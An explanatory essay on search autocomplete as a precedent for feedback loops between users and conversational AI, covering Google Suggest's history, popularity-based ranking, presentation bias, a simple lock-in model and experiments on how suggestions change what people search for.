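# Search autocomplete as a precedent for feedback loops between people and conversational AI

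## What a suggestion loop is and why it matters for conversational AI

Search autocomplete lists complete queries below the search box while a user is still typing. Search engines choose those queries largely from what earlier users searched for. The list may then affect what later users search for, and those searches go into the same records, so an engine can end up learning partly from the effects of its own output. A similar loop could form around chatbots and other conversational AI if their answers influence what people think and ask next, and companies train later systems on those conversations. Search engines have run a version of this loop for two decades, in public and on a very large scale, so their record is the obvious place to look for evidence of how strong such a loop gets.

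### One prefix, once round

Take the letters "prog". Google (2008) used them to explain the feature, which it then called Google Suggest: someone who types "prog" might see "programming", "programming languages", "progesterone" or "progressive". The part of a query that the user has typed so far is the *prefix*. Each complete query that the engine offers in return is a *suggestion*. (The word also covers queries that an engine offers after a search, under a heading such as "related searches".)

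Suppose a student who meant to type "programming jobs" gets as far as "prog", sees "programming languages" at the top of the list, and finds it interesting enough to select. Her browser has already sent "prog" to the engine, which needs the prefix to offer completions. In 2008, Google logged nothing for 98% of these partial-query requests. For a random 2%, it logged data such as IP addresses, which it promised to anonymise within about 24 hours. It kept data from its core web search for longer, partly to improve the quality of results. The *query log*, which is the engine's record of what users typed or selected and when, will include the student's search for "programming languages" but not the "programming jobs" she meant to type.

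Then a program counts the searches in the log. In the simplest design, which *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes as popular in web search, the program keeps the queries that begin with what the user has typed and ranks them by past popularity. The student's search has added one to the count for "programming languages". When the next person types "prog", the program uses that count to rank his suggestions, and if he also takes the top one, the log records his search too.

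A *suggestion loop* is a cycle in which queries train suggestions, which then change later queries. Systems that recommend films or products have the same kind of loop, which *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides into three stages: the system collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the model's output affects what users do next. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) lists a "destructive feedback loop" among the faults of autocompletion that relies on query logs.

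The loop doesn't have to do harm, though. If the student had already planned to type "programming languages", the suggestion would have saved her some keystrokes and the log would be the same as it would have been without the list. Two quantities distinguish these cases. The *unprompted share* is the share of users who would enter a given query if the engine showed no suggestion. The *acceptance rate* is the share of users who take the top suggestion regardless of what they would have typed.

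An example with invented numbers shows how the unprompted share and the acceptance rate combine. Suppose 100 people type "prog", and 30 of them would enter "programming languages" without seeing any suggestions, so the unprompted share is 30%. Now suppose that query is at the top of the list and the acceptance rate is 10%. Ten people take the suggestion, whatever they would otherwise have typed. Of the other 90, 30% (27 people) enter the query on their own. The log then holds 37 entries for "programming languages", seven more than it would without the list.

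The acceptance rate in this sense differs from the click rate, which also counts people who click on a suggestion they were about to type anyway. The list has not changed what those people search for. A researcher also cannot tell from the total of 37 which entries are the extra seven, or even that there are seven. To find that out, the researcher has to compare these users with people who saw no list or a different one.

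Some users may also arrive without a finished query in mind. Conventional autocompletion tries to predict which completed query a user will select from the list. But Block and Joachims (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion* that users often do not know which query would get the best results from the engine they are using. A user's selection is therefore weak evidence that the query was a good one. A user with only a rough idea of what to type also has little reason to reject the suggestions.

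### From optional tool to default

Google's version began as a side project by Kevin Gibbs, a software engineer, who built it in the 20% of working time that Google let employees spend on projects of their own choosing. Gibbs (2004) announced it as Google Suggest in *I've got a suggestion*, a post on the company's blog dated 10 December. It was a new project in Google Labs, the company's home for experiments. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Suggest Beta* (2004) reported that the tool ranked suggestions using data on the overall popularity of searches and did not use the user's own search history.

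Google Suggest stayed optional on the main site for almost four years. On 25 August 2008 Google announced on its blog that Suggest was "graduating from Labs and available by default on the Google.com homepage" (quoted in Google Operating System's *Google Suggest, Enabled by Default*, 2008). eWeek reported that the change reached users over the following week, at first only in English.

Both dates therefore come from Google, but autocomplete launched in 2004 and didn't reach the home page until 2008. Google's *25 biggest moments in Search, from helpful images to AI* gives only 2004, which is the correct launch year but a misleading guide to when suggestions became widely visible. Anyone comparing what people typed before and after suggestions needs to use 2008, though even that date is imprecise because many people must have seen the feature earlier. Search Engine Land's *Google.com Finally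 Gets Google Suggest Feature* lists the places where Google had already put suggestions by then: its browser toolbar, the search box in Firefox, Maps, News, YouTube, the iPhone and the BlackBerry.

Epstein (2017), in *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online*, made two errors about this history. He called Google's 2004 tool the first automated system of its kind and wrote that it became "mandatory" in 2008. (Robert Epstein is a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, and his experiments are among the most disputed in this field.) According to Search Engine Land, several other search engines already had drop-down suggestions when Google launched its own. In 2008 Google made suggestions the default, but users could still turn them off. A member of a webmasters' forum, tedster (2008), reported in *"Google Suggest" becomes default search box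 behavior*, within a day or so of the announcement, that he had done so through an option on the Preferences page.

In September 2010 Google introduced Instant, which ran searches and displayed results while the user was still typing. In *Search now faster than speed of type*, Mayer (2010), Google's vice president for search products, said that Instant would become the core search experience in Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Internet Explorer 8. In October Google renamed Suggest "Google Autocomplete" because the new word fitted a product with automatic queries and automatic results (*This week in search 10/16/10*, 2010). Google also began to store more data, saying in a note added to its 2008 post that it now kept partial queries from Instant for up to two weeks before deleting them.

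Other companies were also adopting search suggestions. When Google changed its default in 2008, Yahoo already had a suggestion tool that Search Engine Land described as more sophisticated, while Microsoft's Live Search offered related searches only beside its results. By May 2010, Google was selling autocompletion for other companies' website search boxes, and it noted that many top sites had started showing suggestions in recent months (Google, 2010). One of the first customers was the travel site Travelocity, which used popular queries to help visitors find new destinations.

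Google now describes a more complicated system than the count of past searches in the "prog" example. According to its help page on autocomplete, its systems still start with common queries that match the prefix, but they also consider the query's language, the user's location, trending interest and the user's own past searches. Some predictions of single words and phrases draw on both real searches and word patterns from across the web. The query log is therefore the main source of suggestions but no longer the only one, so the feedback loop is weaker than it would be if suggestions depended only on the popularity of past searches.

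### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about autocomplete may have any of three things in mind:

- Suggestions change what people type.
- Suggestions change what people believe.
- Changed beliefs alter what people search for later.

The student who switched from "programming jobs" to "programming languages" changed what she typed, but may not have changed any opinion. Google denies that autocomplete is meant to change even what people type. In a 2018 post on how the feature works, it said it calls the items "predictions" because they help people finish "a search they were intending to do". In the terms above, that describes a product with an acceptance rate of about zero, because everyone who takes a suggestion would have typed it anyway. Google had described it differently in the past. In 2004 Gibbs recommended his tool as a way to "learn about things you haven't dreamt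 of", and the Travelocity pitch was also about discovery. Neither description settles whether suggestions change what people search for, because a designer's intentions are a poor guide to how millions of people use a list.

Autocomplete suggestions can change what people believe even when nobody clicks on them. A person who types a neighbour's name and sees it completed with the word "arrested" may become suspicious without having searched for anything about an arrest. Beliefs may also change one step later, when a person accepts a suggestion and sees the results page. In a 2020 post, Google acknowledged that people might take predictions as assertions of fact. It also described a policy on named individuals, in force since 2016, that aims to keep people from forming an impression of someone from predictions alone. Google therefore accepts that this could happen, but measuring how often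 it does, and how far opinions move, requires experiments on suggestions and on the ranking of results.

Suppose the suspicious neighbour goes back a week later and types the name and "arrested" without using a suggestion. The neighbour's belief has altered a later query, but the program that counts logged queries cannot distinguish this search from one prompted by independent curiosity.

The three claims have different consequences for the loop. If suggestions change only what people type, the unprompted share stays the same, and 30 people in 100 still enter "programming languages" when the list is turned off. The distortion is in the log and in the lists the engine derives from it. If suggestions also change beliefs, and those beliefs bring people back to the search box, the engine counts searches that come from opinions its own lists helped form. The unprompted share itself then rises,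 perhaps from 30 to 34, and turning the list off does not immediately undo the increase.

Only this last arrangement is a loop between machine output and human belief, and it requires all three claims to be true. The claim about typing is needed even if people can pick up a belief just by reading the list. If the belief then alters their queries, suggestions have still changed what people type, with a delay. The engine must also keep learning from its log, and Google's own descriptions confirm that it does.

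The experiments in Epstein's 2017 paper recorded which search suggestions people clicked when some were unflattering to a candidate. From these clicks, the paper concludes that leaving out negative suggestions for one side appears to be a powerful way to influence voting preferences. That may be true, but the clicks only show which searches people chose. Measuring a change in votes or opinions requires asking people about them before and after they see the suggestions.

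### Why search is a useful precedent

*Conversational AI* here means a system that uses a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) to answer people in text or speech over several turns. Search autocomplete is a good precedent for it for three reasons. First, search logs are enormous. Google wrote in 2018 that it processed billions of searches a day, and academic researchers have tested autocompletion methods on a log from the internet company AOL. Second, the suggestions are visible. Anyone can type a prefix and read the list that comes up, though the list varies with place and personal history. By the time the Los Angeles Times published *Google's Suggest feature makes for some surprising fill-in-the-blanks* (2009), people were trading the funniest suggestions on Digg and Reddit. A chatbot's reply, by contrast, is usually a single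 piece of prose in a private conversation, with no list of rejected alternatives beside it. Third, autocomplete has been in use for more than twenty years, long enough for people to study it, dispute the studies and run new ones.

The two products have also begun to merge. In May 2026 Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a redesigned search box with suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete" and help the user formulate a question. Users can now go from the summary at the top of the results into a conversation with AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which by Google's count had more than a billion monthly users a year after its debut. Liz Reid, who oversees search at Google, said in GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) that people had started to ask longer questions in more natural language instead of entering fragments and keywords. In the same report the technology analyst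 Carolina Milanesi expected users to lose some of the control they have when they pick from a set of answers. A month later Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Ask Anything Box With Autocomplete* (2026) reported that Google was testing autocomplete in AI Mode's follow-up box, where a user who starts to type a reply to the AI gets a list of ways to finish it.

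## How suggestions are learned from past queries and reinforce themselves

According to Block and Joachims, a search engine has about a tenth of a second to respond to each keystroke and may have between a hundred thousand and a hundred million queries to choose from. It therefore does much of the work beforehand. As the user types, it finds stored queries that match the prefix, ranks them by how often people have searched for them, adjusts the order for the time and the user, and leaves out any the company has decided not to suggest.

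### From prefix to ranked list

The engine first needs a stock of candidate queries. Major search engines use the most frequent queries in their logs, as Bar-Yossef and Kraus explain in *Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion* (2011), while smaller engines with too few users take prominent phrases from the documents they search. The simplest systems look up only queries that begin with exactly the letters typed. Others can also suggest "barack obama" when someone types "ob" or the misspelt "barak". In *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete* (2025), Walmart engineers Rajan, Verma and Liu describe a shopping search that tolerates one wrong character and retrieves the 50 most popular matches, which a second program then puts in order. The shopper will not see any query outside those 50, even if it would suit her well.

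Bar-Yossef and Kraus gave the standard ranking rule, the count of past searches in the "prog" example, its usual name: *MostPopularCompletion*. For each query q that completes the prefix, the program calculates

score(q) = f(q) / Σ f(qᵢ)

where f(q) is the number of times q occurs in the log and the sum runs over every query in the log. The sum is the same for every candidate, so only the counts affect the order. Dividing by the sum turns a count into a share, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the next person will enter q. If the engine knew the true probabilities, its best guess would be the most probable completion, and the rule uses past shares in their place. It therefore assumes, as Cai and de Rijke (2016), in *A Survey of Query Auto Completion in Information Retrieval*, point out, that queries will stay as popular as they have been.

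Researchers usually score a ranking rule by replaying a log of past queries. They cut a logged query short, give the fragment to the program and check where the full query appears in the list of suggestions. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and a list without the query scores 0. The average over the test queries is the *mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR. An MRR of 0.25 can mean that the program always puts the right query fourth, or that it puts it first one time in four and misses it the other three times.

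Bar-Yossef and Kraus tested MostPopularCompletion on a public AOL query log and measured a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of only 0.187 after one typed character. A single letter carries very little information about the intended query, so developers have looked for other clues.

Time is one of them. Cai and de Rijke use Google's search statistics to show a burst of interest in "MH17" in July 2014, when the Malaysia Airlines flight crashed, a weekly cycle for "movie" and a yearly one for "new year". A total over several years would bury "MH17" under older queries at the moment when people most wanted it. An engine can instead count only the last few days, or it can replace the count with a forecast. The simplest forecast is a running average:

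forecast for tomorrow = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × the forecast for today

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old searches lose their weight. More elaborate versions add terms for trends and seasons. In Cai and de Rijke's comparison, methods that combine recent and long-term evidence predict queries best, and recent data alone does better than long-term totals alone. But recent counts are still part of the feedback loop, because people also saw a list of suggestions when they searched yesterday.

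The user's previous searches are another clue. Someone who has just looked up Richard Nixon and now types "am" is more likely to want "american presidents" than "amazon". Bar-Yossef and Kraus built a program that ranks completions by their similarity to the user's recent queries. When those queries were relevant to the new one, its MRR after one character was 48% higher than the popularity rule's, but when they were irrelevant, its MRR was close to zero. A weighted mixture of similarity and popularity beat popularity alone by 31.5% on average. This kind of adjustment can create a much faster loop for a single user, because a suggestion she accepts at the start of a session helps determine her next list before the engine has updated any of its counts.

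Many systems now train a program to weigh these clues together. Walmart's program scores each of the 50 candidates using the query's predicted popularity, how well it matches the prefix, the time of year, the department of the shopper's previous search, the type of device and other factors. It learns mainly from records of what shoppers selected, treating the selected query as the right answer and the rest of the list as wrong answers. These records contain more information than a count of searches, but each comes from a list that an earlier program had already ranked.

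Filtering can then remove suggestions that break a company's rules, such as Google's policy on named individuals. It can block particular phrases more easily than it can address the interest behind them. In *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, Djoerd Hiemstra notes that in 2016 Google removed a completion asking whether Jews are evil, but many similarly offensive completions were still appearing two years later.

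### How the list affects its own training data

*Presentation bias* is the distortion in usage data that arises because people more often choose what an engine shows them, especially near the top of a list. A suggestion is selected more often in first place than it would be in fifth, and a query missing from the list is never selected. Rajan and colleagues attribute the feedback loop in autocomplete to this bias, and *InfoRank* (2024) warns that a similar loop in ranked lists generally may make popular items even more popular.

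Hiemstra argues that a search engine may never detect its mistakes. A user who sees an offensive suggestion may select it because it is confusing or shocking. The engine logs this like any other search, which makes the suggestion more likely to remain. This is plausible, but Hiemstra did not measure how many people select such suggestions out of shock or how long the suggestions last as a result.

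The size of the bias is also hard to measure from clicks. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, analysed about 7 million queries to the search engine AltaVista and found that a result's chance of being clicked was inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.6, so the second result got about a third as many clicks as the first. Some of that drop must come from people not looking further down, and some from the engine having put the better result first. Click counts alone do not separate these two causes, either for search results or for a list of suggestions.

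Presentation bias also affects the usual tests. When researchers test a new program on a log of past selections, it scores well if it puts the same suggestions at the top as the old program did, because people made their selections there. A high mean reciprocal rank (MRR) can therefore result from predicting what users want or from reproducing the old ranking.

### An illustrative model of lock-in

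A small model shows what this kind of feedback can and cannot do. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real engine.

Suppose a prefix has only two completions, A and B, and the engine puts A on top. Let a be the acceptance rate and p be A's unprompted share. By the same arithmetic as in the "prog" example, A's share of the log is

logged share = a + (1 − a)p

If a is 20% and p is 52%, the log shows 61.6% for A.

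The engine now counts the searches and ranks the two completions again. A is still ahead, so it stays on top, and its share is 61.6% in the next round and every round after that. The engine is learning from its own effect on users, but A's lead doesn't grow, because the top position influences 20% of users every time.

The trouble starts when people's interests change. A keeps its place for as long as it has more than half of the logged searches. Setting the logged share equal to one half and solving for p gives

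p = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a)

which is 37.5% when a is 20%. If p falls to 40%, three users in five would rather search for B, yet A still gets 52% of the searches in the log and stays on top. This is *lock-in*: a suggestion keeps its place after most users would no longer choose it unprompted. The same calculation works for B. Had B been on top at the start, A would have needed an unprompted share above 62.5% to replace it. Anywhere between 37.5% and 62.5%, the winner is whichever completion got there first.

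A lower acceptance rate narrows this range. If a is 10%, A loses its place when p falls below about 44%. If a is 50% or more, A always keeps its place, even if nobody would think of it unprompted.

So far the engine has counted only the latest round. An engine that counts all past rounds is slower to change its suggestion. Suppose there are 100 searches a round and A spends ten rounds with an unprompted share of 52%. A gains 23.2 searches on B each round, for a total lead of 232. Then its unprompted share drops to 30%, well below the 37.5% threshold. A now gets 44 searches a round and B gets 56, so B gains 12 a round and needs 20 rounds to overtake A. Counting only recent searches would remove this delay but would not change the threshold, which depends only on the acceptance rate.

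All of this assumes that the list has no effect on what people want. Suppose instead that some of the people who accept A become interested in it, and search for it unprompted later on. To represent this, let p move in each round by a fraction b of the gap between A's logged share and its unprompted share. The gap is a(1 − p), so

new p = p + ab(1 − p)

With a at 20% and b at 5%, the distance between p and 100% shrinks by 1% in every round. It halves about every 69 rounds, so A's unprompted share rises from 52% to 76% after the first 69 and to 88% after the next 69. A now drifts towards taking every search, which it could never do when preferences were fixed, but the drift is slow and never speeds up. The first step is the largest, at a little under half a percentage point.

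Drift can also hide lock-in. If A is at the top of the list with an unprompted share of 40%, that share reaches 50% within 19 rounds. Anyone who then turned off the list to check whether A deserved its place would find that most people wanted A.

Real suggestion lists are longer than the model's, change with each letter typed, and differ between users. People also accept some suggestions far more readily than others, so a is not a single number. The model's most important omission is probably everything else that influences what people search for, such as news, friends and advertising. If these pull A's unprompted share back towards 52%, closing 5% of the distance in each round, the drift stops at 60%. Whether a loop of this kind dominates or has little effect depends on how b compares with outside influences, and neither can be measured from the search log.

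### The earlier debate about popular web pages

Researchers had a similar argument about search results before most people had seen autocomplete. Search engines ranked pages partly by the number of links to them, and people can only link to pages they have found. In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* (2004), Cho and Roy asked whether this made popular pages more popular and kept new ones from being seen. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none.

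Cho and Roy could not switch off search engines to check whether popular pages would have attracted most of the new links without them, so they used a mathematical model. If people only follow links from page to page, a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, meaning the share of users who like it. If they rely entirely on a search engine, visits are proportional to popularity raised to the power 9/4. The exponent comes from measurements showing that clicks fall steeply with rank and that rank depends steeply on popularity. A page that 90% of users like gets 9 times as many visits as a page that 10% like if everyone follows links, and 140 times as many if everyone uses the engine.

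In the model, a new page of the highest quality took less than 25 units of time to become popular without search engines and 1,650 with them, or 66 times as long. Cho and Roy defined a page's quality as the probability that a visitor will like it, and the page's popularity stops growing when it reaches that level. The model with A and B has no such limit once preferences start to move, and it would be more realistic with one, because some people will try a suggestion and decide that it doesn't interest them.

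A new page, however, is worse off than an unlisted query, because users in Cho and Roy's search-only model can find pages only through the engine. A user who wants B can still type it, which is why B still has 38.4% of the log in the first example.

Fortunato and colleagues then tested the prediction against traffic data. The popularity loop implied that a site's traffic should rise with the number of links to it raised to the power 1.8, based on their own measurements, or 2.25, based on Cho and Roy's. If people followed links at random, the power would be 1. In data on 28,164 sites, the power was about 0.8 over the range where a power law fitted. Sites with twice as many links had about 1.7 times the traffic, far less than the 3.5 times implied by the lower prediction.

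Fortunato and colleagues' explanation was that people search for specific things, so most queries bring up a small part of the web, and a page with few links can be at the top of a small set. When they added the observed variation in the number of results to their model, it reproduced the traffic data closely. However, the traffic figures came from people who had installed a particular browser toolbar, and the study compared sites over a single period instead of following the same sites as search engines spread. Fortunato and colleagues accepted that other explanations were possible. McCurley's *Income Inequality in the Attention Economy* similarly concluded from users' browsing habits that search engines distributed attention more evenly than ordinary surfing did, although the most popular sites seemed to be pulling slightly further ahead. McCurley worked at Google, which had an interest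 in the answer.

Wanting something specific should weaken a suggestion loop in a similar way. Each extra letter brings up a new list, and a query that has no chance after "p" may come first after "progest". Lock-in should therefore be strongest after the first few letters, when a single list has to serve people who want very different things. But most clicks on suggestions come after 3 to 12 characters, according to research that Cai and de Rijke summarise. Lock-in is still possible at the shorter end of that range, but the finding is a reason to doubt that one popular completion will take over everything that begins with the same letter.

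### Correcting the data

Engineers have several ways to reduce presentation bias, and each depends on an assumption about why people select what they select.

The best-known method, *inverse-propensity weighting*, gives more weight to clicks in positions where users are less likely to look. If only half of users look as far as the fifth suggestion, each click there counts as two. For search results, *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used weights that rose from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth.

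*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023) describes two ways to get the weights. An engine can shuffle its results for some users and measure how clicks change with position, but those users get worse results. Or it can estimate the weights from ordinary clicks, but then it again has to separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) tries to separate these effects statistically. *Feature-Enhanced Network* used fixed weights calculated from the share of clicks at each position, because real click data also contained invalid clicks and deliberate attacks that might have distorted a learned estimate.

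Even good weights would not remove lock-in. The standard version of the method assumes that a user clicks on an item if she sees it and it is relevant to her, and that position affects only whether she sees it. But the acceptance rate also counts people who take the top suggestion regardless of what they would have typed. Clicks in first place have a weight of 1, so the correction helps a good suggestion that few people noticed but does not discount a poor one that people accepted because it was on top.

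Block and Joachims judge a suggestion by what happens after it, such as a purchase, rather than by whether people select it. Suppose a shopper searches for "running shoes" and buys the fifth result, which would have ranked second for "trail shoes". If her chance of noticing an item is proportional to one divided by its rank, she would have been 2.5 times as likely to notice it after searching for "trail shoes". The program therefore gives "trail shoes" a score of 2.5, against 1 for "running shoes". Under this scheme, a suggestion that leads to poor results will lose its place no matter how many people select it.

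The researchers tested the idea on simulated clicks for Amazon products. By this measure, the program's top suggestion was 1.30 times as useful as the query in the log, and 1.20 times as useful without the correction for position. The correction needs reasonable weights. When the researchers assumed that attention falls off much faster than it did in the simulation, the figure was 1.19, slightly worse than with no correction. On data from an online store, the full method scored 1.98, but this is an estimate from stored records, and a live test would be needed to show whether shoppers benefit.

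A purchase is also a clearer sign of success than most actions on the web. Someone who selects a suggestion about a rumour and then clicks on a page that repeats it produces the same evidence of satisfaction as someone who found a good pair of shoes.

To find searches that the suggestion list had not influenced, Rajan and colleagues took complete queries from sessions in which shoppers had not used autocomplete, and cut them short to create *synthetic prefixes*. For example, "black leather jacket" might be cut to "black l". The program picks the length at random, following the pattern of how far real shoppers type before they select a suggestion. It then sends the prefix to the store's usual lookup, which might return "black leather jacket", "black leather boots" and "black leather gloves". The first counts as the right answer because the shopper typed it, and the other two count as wrong.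 The store can produce millions of such examples without showing anyone a worse list.

They drew 12 million autocomplete events from 30 days of records, used 80% for training and 20% for testing, and tried three mixtures of real and synthetic examples. They scored each mixture on selections from real lists and on queries from general search logs. The figures are changes in MRR compared with the store's existing, simpler ranking program.

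| Training data | Selections from real lists | General searches |
|---|---|---|
| Real selections only | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Half real, half synthetic | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Synthetic only | −2.7% | +1.2% |

Each program did best on the kind of data it had learned from. The program that learned only from selections became better at predicting selections and worse at predicting what people typed in general. This would be expected if lists affect choices, but also if people use autocomplete for some kinds of query and ignore it for others. Rajan and colleagues mention shoppers who type very short queries or paste in long ones. The results show that the two kinds of data differ, but not how much of the difference the list caused.

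The store then tested the new program on live traffic, with half of users getting the old one. MRR rose by 0.79% on Android, 0.92% on iPhones and iPads, 1.25% on the mobile website and 1.49% on the desktop site. (The paper's text gives the range as 0.92% to 1.49%, omitting the Android figure in its table.) The number of clicks per search and the share of shoppers who bought something did not change noticeably. This test compared a neural network with a simpler linear formula, so it does not measure how much the synthetic prefixes contributed. The live MRR also depends on what people select from the list they are shown, so it has the bias that the prefixes were meant to reduce.

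Rajan and colleagues say that the queries in their synthetic data represent unbiased intent, but that is true only if suggestions have no lasting effect. A shopper who learned the phrase "black leather jacket" from last week's suggestions and types it out today looks in the data like someone the suggestions never influenced. In terms of the model, synthetic prefixes can remove the effect of a, but not any change in preferences through b.

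A more drastic remedy is to stop learning suggestions from queries. Hiemstra proposed taking suggestions from the clickable text of links on web pages instead, and tested how well they predicted real searches. He compared them with suggestions from the AOL log, which contains 20 million queries from about 650,000 users between March and May 2006. Queries made before 8 May by 99% of the users supplied 3.3 million different suggestions. He tested both sources on 952 later queries from the remaining 1%. The link texts came from a 2009 web crawl, which left 46 million after he dropped any that occurred fewer than 15 times. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for each source.

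| Typed so far | Query log | Link texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 3 characters | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| 5 characters | 0.227 | 0.180 |
| 1 word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| 2 words | 0.354 | 0.415 |
| 3 words | 0.365 | 0.440 |
| 5 words | 0.366 | 0.443 |

The log did better for short prefixes, where a program has little besides popularity to rely on. The link texts did better from two words onwards. This is encouraging for such a simple method, but it probably overstates the advantage of link texts. The average test query had only 2.6 words, and when a query was shorter than the prefix length being tested, Hiemstra used the whole query as the prefix. In many of the tests in the lower rows, the query was therefore already complete. The score for those queries depends largely on whether the collection contains them, and the collection of link texts was about 14 times as large as the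 log. A log from a major search engine would be far larger than AOL's and might well match the link texts.

The absolute scores also depend heavily on how a researcher prepares the data. Bar-Yossef and Kraus got 0.187 for one character, while Hiemstra got 0.026 on the same log. Hiemstra had removed queries that contained parts of web addresses, which may have been some of the easiest to predict.

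Despite the paper's title, the test did not measure misinformation. Hiemstra left that for later work and noted that people can manipulate links too, and that suggestions from links might be slower to reflect new events. Using link texts breaks the direct connection between what people search for and what the engine suggests next, but a longer, slower connection remains because people who write web pages also use search engines.

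An engine could keep its log and still detect lock-in by adding some randomness to the list. Pandey, Roy and colleagues recommended this for search results in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, because the popularity of a new page is a poor sign of its quality. For suggestions, the engine could put A on top for half of users and B on top for the other half. With an acceptance rate of 20% and an unprompted share of 40% for A, A would get 52% of the searches in the first group and 32% in the second. Its average of 42% would correctly put it behind B, and the 20-point difference between the groups would equal the acceptance rate.

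## How suggestions change what people type

Companies often run experiments that show some users suggestions that others don't see, usually to find out whether the suggestions increase sales. If the company assigns users to groups at random, a large difference in what the groups search for almost certainly comes from the suggestions. These experiments are the best evidence on whether suggestions change queries, but most took place in shopping apps. The two best-known cases from Google, a suggestion it removed in 2016 and its failed attempt to track flu from searches, have no comparison group, so they support much weaker conclusions.

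### Experiments in shopping apps

The simplest test compares a suggestion with an empty search bar. In *How Does Prepopulating Search Bars with Keywords Affect Online Consumer Behavior?* (2025), Chenshuo Sun of Renmin University of China randomly assigned 72,587 consumers on a large shopping platform to an empty bar or one prefilled with a keyword. The keyword was a trending product category, a niche category, or something based on the person's recent browsing.

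Trending keywords made people 10.4% more likely to buy something and raised their spending by 8.8%. For personalized keywords the figures were 21% and 17%, and niche keywords had little effect. People who saw a trending keyword entered as many queries of their own as people who saw an empty search bar, so the suggested search added to their usual ones rather than replacing them. People who saw a personalized keyword entered fewer queries of their own. Sun describes this drop as offsetting the gain in purchases, but the publisher's summary, *Prepopulated Search Bars Can Significantly Boost Online Sales, According to Research* (INFORMS, 2025), describes both trending and personalized keywords as increasing sales overall.

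All the keywords appeared in the same place on the screen, so the niche result is evidence against the idea that people will accept whatever a search box suggests.

*Recommending What to Search* (Zheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied a food-delivery app that already had autocomplete. For 30 days, some of the 58,519 users in the trial also saw recommended queries. To choose these, the app looked for queries that the same people tended to make, added others with a similar meaning, and discarded any that were too close to what the user had entered. A ranking program then picked the best candidates for each user. The table gives approximate changes compared with users who had only autocomplete.

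| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Generic queries, such as "fast food" | +2.4% |
| Queries for a particular restaurant or dish | no clear change |
| Average length of a query | −0.6% |
| Food categories searched | +1.1% |
| Food categories new to the user | +1.3% |
| Orders from new restaurants | +1.3% |
| Orders from familiar restaurants | −1.0% |

The query counts exclude the recommended queries, so the recommendations also affected what people entered on their own. Total purchases rose by 1–2%. The company later gave the feature to all its users, according to *Recommending What to Search* (2025), Nanyang Technological University's summary of the trial.

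In this trial, what people searched for and bought became more varied, although a popularity loop should narrow both. Sales were also spread more evenly across restaurants and types of food. The tool's design explains at least part of this. It discarded near-repeats, and only about a third of the food categories overlapped between the queries it recommended and the ones people typed. A program that ranks completions by past popularity has no rule against near-repeats. The trial shows that suggestions learned from past behaviour can widen people's searches if a company builds them to do so, but it provides little evidence about lists that weren't designed for variety.

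The gains also appeared only at weekends, when Zheng and colleagues suggest people may have time to browse. Novelty is a less likely explanation, because orders still rose when the researchers left out each user's first three sessions.

A second experiment, reported in *Priming in Search* by Zheng, Tong and colleagues, tested something closer to a pure popularity list. Working with the researchers, the Chinese services platform Meituan showed some users a list of popular types of search that it had compiled from everyone's queries. Those users made more broad searches and fewer specific ones. They spent less time composing queries, and their queries were shorter and closer to the list. They then looked at more products and bought more. *Priming in Search* shows that suggestions affect queries, which is half of the loop, but not whether the popular searches then became even more popular.

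### Suggestions that people learn from

The longest of the shopping trials also gives some evidence on whether suggestions affect what people later search for unprompted. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search*, studied 505,485 consumers on a Chinese shopping platform. When someone in the treatment group searched for a general term such as "headphones", the app showed pictures and words for narrower searches, such as "over-ear" or "in-ear". The control group saw only the products.

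On a person's first day in the trial, the tool increased searches for the suggested queries by 495%, from a low base. The control group made about 1 such search per 100 people, and the treatment group made about 6. General searches did not fall, because people had to make one before the narrower suggestions appeared. Spending did not clearly change that day either.

Over 24 weeks, people with the tool placed 1.6% more orders and spent 3.2% more than the control group, although both groups searched about as often. As in the food-delivery trial, less popular products gained most. Spending on the ten best-selling products in each category barely changed, while spending on products ranked below 10,000 rose by 6%.

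Fang and colleagues also report that people with the tool used longer search terms and used its words in their independent searches. Nearly nine-tenths of the additional spending came from searches for which the tool offered no help. One would expect this if people had learned how to search from the suggestions, and it is a reason to think that suggestions can change the unprompted share as well as the log. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, because the estimate for those other searches was about 55 yuan per person, with a margin of error of roughly 51 yuan either way. Learning the word "halterneck" is also a modest change, since a shopper may have wanted that style of dress all along and not known what to call it.

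Each platform had a commercial interest in the results. Zheng works in Meituan's search department as well as at a university, and one of Fang's co-authors works for the company that supplied the data.

### Worse suggestions and lower positions

The largest experiment took place outside shopping, in a Chinese app that people use for news, videos and general searches. The company was new to search and paid a leading search engine for extra autocomplete suggestions. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) had the company withhold these extra suggestions from about half of 2.4 million users for 108 days in 2021. Both groups saw about nine suggestions at a time, but the group without the extra suggestions saw only ones from the company's own data.

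Users with the poorer list clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often and used the search button 5.7% more, but the total number of searches did not change. So people notice what a list contains, and some ignore it when it gets worse. But the fall in clicks was small. The company's own suggestions may have been almost as good as the ones it removed, or many people may accept a reasonable suggestion even when a better one is missing. The click rate is not enough to tell which.

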